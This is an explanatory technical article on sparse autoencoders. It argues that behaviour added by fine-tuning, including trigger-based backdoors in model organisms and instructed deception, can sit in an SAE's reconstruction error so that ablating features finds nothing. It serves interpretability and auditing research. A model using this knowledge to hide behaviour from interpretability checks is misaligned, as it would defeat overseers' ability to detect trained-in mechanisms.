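# Fine-tuned behaviour hidden in the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders

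## What a sparse autoencoder keeps, what it leaves out, and what ablation tests

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to interpret a larger one. It takes the vector of numbers that a language model computes at some layer and approximates it as a sum of a few learned directions. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a tone. To study a behaviour, researchers look for the directions behind it, switch them off, and check whether the behaviour goes away. But the sum rarely matches the vector exactly, and the remainder, called the error term, can still affect the model's output. If training has placed a behaviour's signal in the error term, switching off directions may change nothing. Researchers may then wrongly conclude that the model has no mechanism for the behaviour.

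### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. This vector, called the residual stream, has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back, and what an early layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it.

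Most interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked how many such directions a network can use. A space of n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions are not exactly orthogonal, features interfere with each other, and one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

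In the simplest demonstration by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, an investigator can't expect to read an activation one coordinate at a time, and needs a list of more directions than the activation has coordinates. An SAE is an attempt to learn that list from data.

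### The autoencoder and its error term

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A year later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. The basic construction is the same in both. Let x be the activation at one layer and one token. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function σ:

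z = σ(W x + b_enc)

The vector z has one non-negative entry for each feature. There are many more features than x has dimensions, but on any given token nearly all the entries are zero. A decoder then builds an approximation of x, the reconstruction:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, usually scaled to length one so that zᵢ alone gives the size of its contribution, and b is a constant bias. The directions together form the dictionary. (Many papers say "latent" where others say "feature".) The error term is what the reconstruction misses:

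ε = x − x̂, and therefore x = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + ε

The second equation is exact for every SAE because ε is defined as whatever the SAE leaves over. This definition doesn't imply that ε is random or unimportant. Some researchers call the unexplained part of activations dark matter, and it has considerable statistical structure. Some papers also call ε the "SAE residual", which is confusing because the name has nothing to do with the residual stream.

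Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S(z), penalises a decomposition for using too many features, and the coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for sparsity. The two aims conflict, so keeping the list of features short and readable means accepting some error. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser decomposition usually reconstructs less well.

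SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

- ReLU sets negative encoder values to zero, and a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) pushes the rest towards zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes all others, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes values below it and passes values above it unchanged; its usual penalty counts the active features (the L0 norm).

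The choice of sparsity method affects what ends up in the error term ε. An L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so ReLU SAEs trained with one systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If a direction has true strength 5 and the SAE assigns it 4, one unit of that direction remains in ε even though the dictionary contains a feature for it. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this shrinkage but have a sharp cutoff. A feature that falls just below the cutoff contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its whole signal goes into ε unless other active features capture some of it.

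### Measuring what is missing

Two numbers commonly summarise the quality of an SAE. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means no better than predicting the average activation. Values vary widely even among official releases. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) lists an FVU of 0.011 for an SAE on Google's Gemma 3 1B and 0.267 for one on Gemma 2, even though the Gemma 2 SAE uses about 89 active features per token and the Gemma 3 SAE uses about 11.

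FVU measures only geometry, while the other number measures the effect on the model's predictions. To obtain it, the researcher performs a reconstruction splice, replacing x with x̂ during the forward pass and letting the later layers run on the substitute, and then measures the rise in cross-entropy, the model's average loss when predicting the next token. SAEs with similar FVU can raise this loss by different amounts. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public release of SAEs for Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raise the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of attention or feed-forward layers, although FVU is roughly the same at all three places.

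The rise in loss can look small or large depending on the comparison used to report it. A common score compares splicing in the reconstruction with setting the activation to zero, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. By that score, the 16-million-feature SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance. They preferred to compare the loss with that of models trained with less compute. With the same SAE's reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

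Neither measure is a good test of whether the SAE captures one particular behaviour. McDougall and colleagues compute theirs over 2,048 sequences of ordinary text, and this kind of average barely changes if the SAE fails only on the rare tokens where a trained-in behaviour is active. A low FVU is therefore evidence only that the SAE reconstructs activations well on typical text. The direct way to check a specific behaviour is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether the behaviour survives.

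### Two operations called ablation

To test whether a set S of features causes a behaviour, researchers remove the set and run the model again. There are two ways to do it. Error-preserving ablation subtracts the chosen features from the original activation:

x − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ dᵢ

Ablation inside the reconstruction subtracts them from the SAE's approximation:

x̂ − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ dᵢ

The two vectors differ by exactly ε, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The first vector keeps ε, and the second removes it along with the chosen features.

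Papers use the term "feature ablation" both for interventions that keep the reconstruction error ε and for those that remove it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) define it as subtraction from the residual stream, which keeps ε. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) define it as zeroing features before the decoder runs and replacing the activation with the decoder's output, which removes ε. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) state in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that their interventions keep the SAE error term, but when a paper doesn't specify this, readers have to check the formula.

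Both forms of ablation can reveal a feature set that drives a behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively whether factual statements were true or false. They kept the error term, which was not small (a normalised error of 0.21). Removing 54 features identified by both a truth probe and the model's gradients flipped the answer on 27 percent of statements, compared with about 1 percent for random features. This is good evidence that those features affect the output. The answers that did not flip are much harder to interpret, because other features, the error term, or a wide initial margin between the two answers could each have kept them unchanged.

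Suppose now that the signal lies mostly in ε. A behaviour appears whenever the activation's strength along some direction is at least 5. On a triggering prompt the strength is 10, with 3 from the active features and 7 from the error term. Error-preserving ablation of every relevant feature leaves 7, so the behaviour continues. This is a null result, meaning that the intervention leaves the behaviour unchanged within measurement noise, and the investigator may wrongly infer that no mechanism is there. Null results can also have other causes, such as redundancy. Ablation inside the reconstruction starts from 3, so the behaviour has stopped before any feature is removed. If the investigator compares the result with the untouched model, ablating any set of features, even irrelevant ones, will seem to have stopped the behaviour.

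The first form can miss a mechanism, and the second can lead to a false attribution. The usual way to avoid the false attribution is to change the baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ablates a feature inside the reconstruction and compares the result with the full reconstruction, so the two runs differ only in that feature. This correctly isolates the feature's effect, but a signal in ε is missing from both runs, so the comparison can't detect it and again gives a null result.

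Antoun and colleagues study models that switch from English to French or German when a known trigger phrase appears. They report an ablation only if the model still switches language at least half the time with the full reconstruction spliced in. This check keeps them from mistaking damage done by the splice for an effect of removing features. It also excludes the cases where the error term may have carried the behaviour, and an SAE can pass even if its reconstruction loses much of that behaviour. If the splice lowered the switching rate from 95 percent to 55, the SAE would pass, and the ablation would measure only the effect on the remaining 55 percent.

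Two further interventions change a feature without removing it. Clamping sets feature j to a chosen value c. Steering adds a multiple α of the feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active. The table gives both in their error-preserving form, though a researcher can also clamp inside the reconstruction.

| Operation | Vector passed to later layers | Error term | If the behaviour depends wholly on ε |
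|---|---|---|---|
| Error-preserving ablation | x − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ dᵢ | kept | behaviour continues |
| Reconstruction splice | x̂ | deleted | behaviour stops with no feature removed |
| Ablation inside the reconstruction | x̂ − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ dᵢ | deleted | behaviour is absent whatever the set S |
| Clamping | x + (c − zⱼ) dⱼ | kept | behaviour continues unless the new value counteracts it |
| Steering | x + α dⱼ | kept | as for clamping |

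Clamping a feature to zero ablates it, and clamping it to its average value is what Guo and colleagues call mean-ablation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the error-preserving approach to an image model. It keeps the original activation and adds only the selected feature's change, because decoding the edited features directly would mix in reconstruction errors across all dimensions.

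Unlike ablation, steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour. The direction dⱼ is sufficient if adding it to the model's activations on an ordinary prompt produces the behaviour. The trained model may still produce the behaviour by another route, including one through ε, so when ablation has no effect, successful steering does not show which route the model uses.

### Fine-tuned models and base dictionaries

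The problem is most pressing for behaviours that a model acquires through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) describes the supervised form, in which the data are pairs of prompts and desired responses and training minimises −Σ log p(response | prompt).

Training can update every weight, as Chopra's does, or it can use low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The layer then uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction can change the matrix's output along at most r directions, and LoRA does not require those directions to align with an SAE's features.

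Researchers often study fine-tuning with model organisms, models that they train to have a known behaviour, such as responding to a secret trigger or concealing a habit. The investigator therefore knows that a mechanism for the behaviour exists. If ablating features has no effect on the behaviour, the reason cannot be that there was no mechanism to find.

To look inside such a model, investigators commonly use a base dictionary, which was trained on the model before fine-tuning. ("Base" is relative, since Chopra's starting point was already a chat model.) One reason is the cost of training a new dictionary. McDougall and colleagues describe comprehensive, high-quality SAE suites as costly to train compared with simpler tools such as probes, and few investigators would train one for every small variant of a model. Another reason is that a frozen dictionary makes it possible to compare the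 model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature is the same direction in both, any existing description of it remains usable, and a change in its activation must come from the model.

An SAE trained on a base model can work well on a fine-tuned one. *DLM-Scope* tested this on Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, and found that base and retrained SAEs behaved almost identically in the instruction-tuned model at every layer tested except the deepest (*DLM-Scope*, 2026). But an SAE can fit worse when the model changes. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, deleting the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights raised the same SAE's FVU from 0.011 to 0.077 and reduced the number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. Pruning is a cruder change than fine-tuning, and averages like these cannot be used to locate any one behaviour. Still, a base SAE is trained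 on data from a model that does not yet have the new behaviour, so its training loss did not reward reserving a feature for whatever fine-tuning would later add.

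## Why ablating features can change nothing

A base dictionary splits whatever fine-tuning did to an activation into a part that features express and a part that they miss. Take one prompt, one layer and one token. Let x_B be the base model's activation there and x_F the fine-tuned model's. The same SAE gives a reconstruction and an error term for each, so the activation difference is

Δx = x_F − x_B = (x̂_F − x̂_B) + (ε_F − ε_B) = Δx̂ + Δε

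The SAE's bias cancels in the subtraction, so Δx̂ contains only changes in feature activations, and Δε contains the rest of the change in the model's activations. An investigator who compares feature activations before and after fine-tuning sees only Δx̂.

Suppose that the later layers produce the behaviour according to a linear readout, a weighted sum s(x) = w · x in which the vector w holds one weight per coordinate. Fine-tuning then changes the score by w · Δx̂ + w · Δε. Error-preserving ablation of a set S of features gives

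s(x_F − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ dᵢ) = w · x_F − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Ablating a feature changes the score by the feature's activation times the dot product of its direction with the readout w. *PhysSAE* (2026) derives the same product for ablations in neural networks that solve physics equations. The reconstruction error ε_F contributes w · ε_F to the score, and ablating any set of features S leaves that contribution unchanged. If w is orthogonal to the direction of every active feature, ablation has no effect on the score, even when S is the whole dictionary.

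### A worked example

An SAE for a three-dimensional activation has two features, d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 0), and no bias. On some prompt, the base activation is (3, 2, 0.1) and the fine-tuned activation is (3.1, 2, 0.6). The features reproduce the first two coordinates exactly, so the error term is (0, 0, 0.1) before fine-tuning and (0, 0, 0.6) after. The readout is w = (0, 0, 4), so the behavioural score is four times the third coordinate.

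| Run | Vector passed on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base activation | (3, 2, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuned activation | (3.1, 2, 0.6) | 2.4 |
| Feature 1 ablated, error kept | (0, 2, 0.6) | 2.4 |
| Feature 2 ablated, error kept | (3.1, 0, 0.6) | 2.4 |
| Both ablated, error kept | (0, 0, 0.6) | 2.4 |
| Reconstruction splice | (3.1, 2, 0) | 0 |

The error term holds 2.6 percent of the fine-tuned activation's squared norm (0.36 of 13.97) and the entire score. By the usual measures this is a good SAE. However, the error term accounts for 96 percent of the squared norm of the activation difference, (0.1, 0, 0.5). The reconstruction splice removes the behaviour, but it also removes the 0.4 that was there before fine-tuning, so a splice alone can't show that the lost signal was new.

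A small change to the readout produces a different mistake. With w = (0.5, 0, 4), the score rises from 1.9 to 3.95 during fine-tuning, and the error term accounts for 2.0 of the 2.05 increase. Ablating feature 1 lowers the score to 2.4. If the behaviour needs a score of 3, it stops, and the investigator may name feature 1 as the mechanism that fine-tuning installed. Yet feature 1 contributed almost as much in the base model (1.5) as in the fine-tuned one (1.55). The error term's contribution always survives the ablation, but this doesn't guarantee a null result, even when the error term carries the signal. The result is null if the readout gives the ablated features little weight.

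In real SAEs, too, reconstruction quality is only weakly related to behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B, testing how well the separate effects of features predict their combined effect. Across 1,800 prompt-level measurements for each of three behaviours, the fraction of variance unexplained, a measure of reconstruction error, had rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 with errors in predicting the sign of the behavioural effect. A direct measure of how far the features' effects were from additive had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the same errors. These results are about the combined effects of features, not the effect of the SAE's error term.

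### Why training leaves such a direction out

The example simply assumes that the dictionary has no third feature. There are several reasons why an SAE might end up that way.

A sparse autoencoder may leave a direction in its reconstruction error because the direction accounts for too little variance to offset the sparsity penalty. Suppose a direction is orthogonal to all the others and has strength a on some token. If a feature represents it with activation z under an L1 penalty, it contributes (a − z)² + λz to that token's loss. The best choice is z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is at most λ/2. With λ = 0.3, the base model's strength of 0.1 is below the limit of 0.15, so the loss is lowest when the direction stays in the error term. With a penalty of λ per active feature instead, using the feature lowers the loss only if a² exceeds λ. Neither rule contains w, so the loss would be the same however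 much the direction affected the output.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) made this objection to reconstruction training in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's output distribution when spliced into the model. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an SAE trained this way raised the model's loss by 0.144 with 27.5 active features per token. An SAE trained on reconstruction used 69.4 for a similar increase (0.145), so many of its features represented structure that mattered little to the output. The new method would not automatically fix a dictionary trained on the base model, though, because it preserves the base model's outputs.

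Large but uninformative components of an activation can also use up an SAE's limited number of active features. Some tokens have massive activations, in which a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that on such tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active features were associated with the direction of greatest variance. Handling that direction separately improved the reconstruction of everything else.

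Rarity has a similar effect. If a direction has strength a on a fraction p of training tokens, a dedicated feature can reduce the average squared error by at most p a². At strength 0.6, the maximum reduction is 0.00036 for a direction active on one token in a thousand, and a thousandth of that for one active on one token in a million. The dictionary has a limited number of features, so the rarer direction is likely to be left without one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from image models: the concept "purple underparts" occurs in so few bird photographs that the SAE had too little training signal to learn a feature for it. If only fine-tuning adds a signal, p may be close to zero in a base dictionary's training data.

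The dictionary can also contain the right direction while the encoder fails to activate it. If the example had a third feature (0, 0, 1) with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned strength of 0.6 would be too low to activate it, and ablating the feature would subtract nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that, in toy models, a decoder direction can match a true feature although the encoder never activates it when the feature is present. An investigator can check for this by reading the encoder's values before the threshold is applied.

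Finally, an SAE feature is a single direction, but a signal's direction may vary. If fine-tuning adds the same combination of coordinates every time, one feature can represent it, however many coordinates it involves. But suppose the signal's direction varies from prompt to prompt within a nine-dimensional subspace. A signal of strength 0.6 spread evenly over nine orthogonal features has strength 0.2 along each. With λ = 0.5 the limit is 0.25, so the SAE would drop this signal, even though it would represent one of the same strength along a single feature. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) discusses the related idea that part of the error persists as SAEs grow because activations have components too dense for sparse one-dimensional features to capture.

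Training can move an SAE away from a correct dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) generated synthetic data with known features and allowed the SAE fewer active features than the data used. The true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained dictionary that mixed correlated features reached 2.73. The paper also proves that the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss in this situation. A signal can then be split between features labelled as something else and the reconstruction error ε.

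These are reasons to expect the problem, but only measurement can show whether fine-tuning signals fall outside the features. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* gives some evidence for one kind of signal, traces of which documents a model was fine-tuned on. Detectors trained on SAE reconstructions were worse at telling whether a document had been in the fine-tuning data. Detectors trained on the error term recovered much of the loss, and did better than the reconstruction detectors in ten model–SAE settings. So the signal is weaker in the features and can be read from the error, but this doesn't show that the model uses the signal to produce any behaviour.

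### Other explanations of a null result

A null result has at least five other possible causes, and some of them are common.

The investigator may have ablated the wrong features. Researchers usually pick features whose activations go along with the behaviour on natural prompts, and Guo and colleagues asked whether such discovery scores predict the effect of an intervention. What they wanted to predict is the first-order effect, which they call intervention attribution:

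α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Guo and colleagues give a simple example of how a feature can get a high discovery score even though editing it has no effect. Two activation coordinates always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. A linear probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but editing that coordinate changes nothing. They prove more generally that if an edit moves activations outside the directions in which they naturally vary, statistics from natural prompts cannot determine the size or sign of its effect. Natural prompts only provide evidence about how the output responds along those directions. The result assumes a broad class of possible response functions, and access to the model's gradients removes the difficulty.

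They then ablated single features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among ablations that had some effect, gradients predicted its sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases and linear probes in 17 to 35 percent. The probes scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and a probe that reads only the last token predicts zero for any feature active only on earlier tokens. In an example they picked after seeing the results, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at probability 0.349. Ablating the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed that probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

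The deception experiment by Tiwari and colleagues also supports this. Features that ranked high for the truth probe alone flipped 6 percent of answers, while those that the model's gradients also picked out flipped up to 27 percent. An investigator who used only the probe would have come close to a null result, even though other features had a clear effect. Gradients can also help test the rival hypothesis, because the product ∇F · Δε estimates how much of the behaviour comes through the change in the error term. Computing it needs only the backward pass already used to rank features.

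A second possibility is that the effect is spread over many features. If a hundred features each contribute 0.1 to a total score of 10, and the behaviour appears at any score of at least 5, ablating the top twenty leaves the score at 8 and the behaviour still appears. How widely a signal is spread depends partly on the SAE. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that removing the top 50 features of a standard SAE on a video model lowered a probe's action-recognition accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. With an SAE trained to keep features stable over time, removing just 10 features lowered it by 9.3 points. Someone who ablated only 10 features in each SAE might have drawn opposite conclusions from the two.

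Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) lists observations of it in attention layers and in models whose layers have been swapped. In a well-studied circuit for completing sentences with the right name, backup attention heads take over when researchers ablate the main ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that at least some of the apparent repair in that circuit comes from components that already oppose each other in the intact model.

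Normalisation is another known contributor, because transformer layers rescale their input before using it. In the worked example, if the readout acted on the activation after scaling to length one, the fine-tuned score would be 0.64. Ablating feature 1 would shorten the vector before scaling, so the unchanged error term would make up a larger share of it and the score would rise to 1.15. An ablation that increases a behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the feature was suppressing it.

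The investigator may also have ablated features at the wrong layer or token. The behaviour may arise after the chosen layer, or attention may carry its signal from a token that the ablation didn't touch. Guo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models, about a third of the selected features had a non-negligible effect that the last-token probe did not predict. Almost all of these features were never active at the last token, so ablating them there would have done nothing.

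Lastly, the measure may be too coarse. If the behaviour counts as present whenever a score exceeds 5, an ablation that lowers the score from 10 to 6 appears to have no effect. The change from 0.349 to 0.403 in the Turkish example may not change the generated text either. Log-probabilities, or the margin between two candidate answers, reveal effects that a count of outputs would miss.

### A case where error-preserving ablation works

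Error-preserving ablation can have an effect, and an experiment by Hoang and colleagues serves as a positive control. They studied how Gemma-2-2B learns from examples in its prompt, using four tasks: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, matching made-up labels to words, completing rules about fictional categories, and translating words. For each task, they chose features that were active on at least 90 percent of the examples and consistently active across prompt templates. This gave between 4 and 78 features for each task and SAE. They then ablated each set at the last token of the prompt and added the original error term back, which they did not do in their analysis of single features.

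The model had answered every test example correctly before the ablation. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Each combination also had 20 control ablations, which removed the same number of features, chosen to be active about as often and as strongly as the original ones. In every combination, the controls reduced accuracy less on average. For example, removing nine features of a TopK SAE cut accuracy on the label task to 18.4 percent, while the controls left it at 93.6 percent.

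The type of SAE made a large difference. On the same label task, removing 25 features of a ReLU SAE left accuracy at 76.5 percent. The two SAEs decompose the same activations, so the difference can't come from the mechanism in the model. The ReLU SAE might leave more of the signal in its error term, or spread it over features that the selection rule missed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested a skill from pretraining, which the SAEs' training data could have included, rather than a behaviour added by fine-tuning.

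### Swapping the reconstruction and the error

The decomposition of Δx suggests a more direct test, which is to run both models on the same prompt and then give the fine-tuned model's later layers the reconstruction from one model plus the error from the other. In the worked example, the base reconstruction plus the fine-tuned error is (3, 2, 0.6), which scores 2.4. The fine-tuned reconstruction plus the base error is (3.1, 2, 0.1), which scores 0.4. The change in behaviour in this example therefore comes entirely from the error term.

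Real later layers aren't linear, so the two contributions need not add up to the total. Let F be the behavioural score that the fine-tuned model's later layers produce from a given vector. Four runs are enough to separate the parts:

- feature effect: F(x̂_F + ε_B) − F(x_B)
- error effect: F(x̂_B + ε_F) − F(x_B)
- interaction: F(x_F) − F(x̂_F + ε_B) − F(x̂_B + ε_F) + F(x_B)

The three terms sum to F(x_F) − F(x_B). *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to two different factors, whether the model is clean or poisoned and whether the input is clean or triggered. The interaction is large when the behaviour depends on both the features and the error term, for instance if a feature must be active before a later layer responds to the error term.

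| Base reconstruction + fine-tuned error | Fine-tuned reconstruction + base error | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour | no behaviour | the error term carries the change |
| no behaviour | behaviour | the features carry it, and the ablation missed them |
| behaviour | behaviour | either part is enough, or later layers compensate |
| no behaviour | no behaviour | the behaviour needs both parts |

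This design addresses most of the rival explanations. It changes every feature at once, so the result doesn't depend on picking the right features or on how many share the effect. It also sets features to their values in the base model, which is a milder change than setting them all to zero. The run with the complete base activation checks the location. If the behaviour persists in that run, the signal must reach the output through other tokens or arise in later layers, and the swap at this site provides no evidence about the error term. The investigator still has to choose a sensitive score, preferably a continuous one.

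Compensation is harder to exclude. If the features carry the behaviour but later layers restore it when the features are missing, the first hybrid in the table will show the behaviour even though its error term contributes nothing. Both hybrids are needed to detect this, because only the reverse hybrid, which will also show the behaviour, reveals the problem.

Neither model would produce a hybrid activation, so the disturbance itself can also change the behaviour, regardless of what Δε encodes. The natural control is to add a random vector of the same norm as Δε to the base activation. For a linear readout in d dimensions, a random vector of length r changes the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of r‖w‖/√d. In the example, r = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 4, so with Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.04, while Δε changes the score by 2.0. *Size-Matched Nulls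 Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies a similar control to a vision model, replacing an ablation with perturbations that have the same norm and position but don't preserve its relation to what the ablated block computed. Since SAE errors tend to disturb models more than random vectors do, a stricter control would take Δε from prompts without the behaviour and rescale it to the same norm.

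Even a clean result would apply to only one SAE, because the error term changes when the features do. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports interventions on an earlier feature in which the exact new feature activations were patched in at a later layer, but the error term was kept from before the intervention. The resulting change in the output differed from the true change by 0.136 logits on average, where the average change was 0.234. The median difference was much smaller (0.026), and there were only 20 interventions, all on one task. Still, an investigator should run the encoder again on each hybrid to see whether features that were off have turned on.

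Some studies have run parts of this test. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) performs half of a swap within one model, moving feature activations between prompts that pose the same problem in different languages while keeping the receiving prompt's error term. A similar exchange between triggered and untriggered prompts would suit models such as Antoun and colleagues' language-switching models.

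Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the full design in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained jointly on both models' activations. They built both hybrids at layer 13, ran the chat model's later layers on them over 512 conversations, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. The starting distance was the KL divergence when the later layers ran on the unmodified base activation.

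Over full responses, the chat reconstruction with the base error closed 59 percent of that distance, and the base reconstruction with the chat error closed slightly more. The error term therefore carried at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the features did. The two reductions add up to more than 100 percent, so they aren't shares of a total. On the first nine tokens measured, where the two models differ most, the chat reconstruction closed 78 percent and the chat error did more than twice as badly. The pattern was the same for two types of crosscoder, one of which largely avoids the shrinkage that can push a feature's signal into the error.

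This is good evidence that fine-tuning can act through an error term, but it falls short of the test described above in three ways. The distance covers everything that distinguishes a chat model from its base, not one trained-in behaviour. Minder and colleagues' baselines don't include a random perturbation of equal norm. Finally, a crosscoder divides the activation differently from a base dictionary. It computes one activation per feature from both models together and lets only the feature's direction and length differ between them. If chat-tuning makes an existing feature more active on certain tokens, a base dictionary can register this in Δx̂, but a crosscoder may leave some of the change in the error terms.

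## What statistical studies find in the error term

Minder and colleagues' hybrids show that an error term can carry much of what chat-tuning adds to a model, but they do not show what the error term consists of. Since 2024 several groups have studied the error itself, on ordinary text and in models with no planted behaviour. They measured how much error remains as dictionaries grow, how strongly it affects the output, and how much of it can be predicted from the activation. The measurements give little support to the view that the error is unstructured noise that later layers ignore, which an investigator could disregard when an ablation fails.

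### A floor under the reconstruction error

A wider dictionary has room for more features, so one might expect the error to vanish as dictionaries grow. In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from one layer of GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With n features in the dictionary and k active on each token, the formula is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

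The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows. The second doesn't contain n, so if the formula held at every n, that much error would remain however large the dictionary became. With 32 active features (k = 32), this floor is 0.20. Enlarging the dictionary from 131,000 to 16.8 million features reduces the first term from 0.22 to 0.10, and the floor then makes up two thirds of the total. Raising k to 128 lowers the floor only to 0.18.

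Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor, because an SAE with unlimited features could place a direction near every possible activation and reconstruct it with a single feature. They kept the constant term because the formula fitted substantially worse without it. Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure. As an extreme case, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noice in 768 dimensions. The error fell as n^−0.04, where n is the number of features, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. Doubling the dictionary removes about 3 percent of the error on noise and 16 percent on real activations. The floor may therefore be a component that shrinks very slowly, which is hard to tell from a constant over a limited range of widths.

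The formula came from a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves to 844 released SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a floor. Within each model, the floor was higher at layers where activations vary in more directions locally (a higher intrinsic dimension) and lie on a more curved surface.

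Six layers are weak evidence, and dimension and curvature are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 synthetic surfaces, varying the two properties separately. Dimension mainly predicted how fast the error fell as SAE width increased. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51 percent of its variation against 23 percent for dimension, and the SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error. This is probably because a sum of a few fixed directions stays within a flat space, so it can follow a curved surface closely only near one point. The mismatch grows with the square of the distance from that point. It is still unknown whether this error would persist in real models at unlimited width.

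The released SAEs improve with width, but slowly at some layers, and these curves don't show which signals a wider dictionary would pick up first. An investigator who suspects that the features are missing a signal therefore can't count on a wider dictionary to capture it.

### How much the error changes the output

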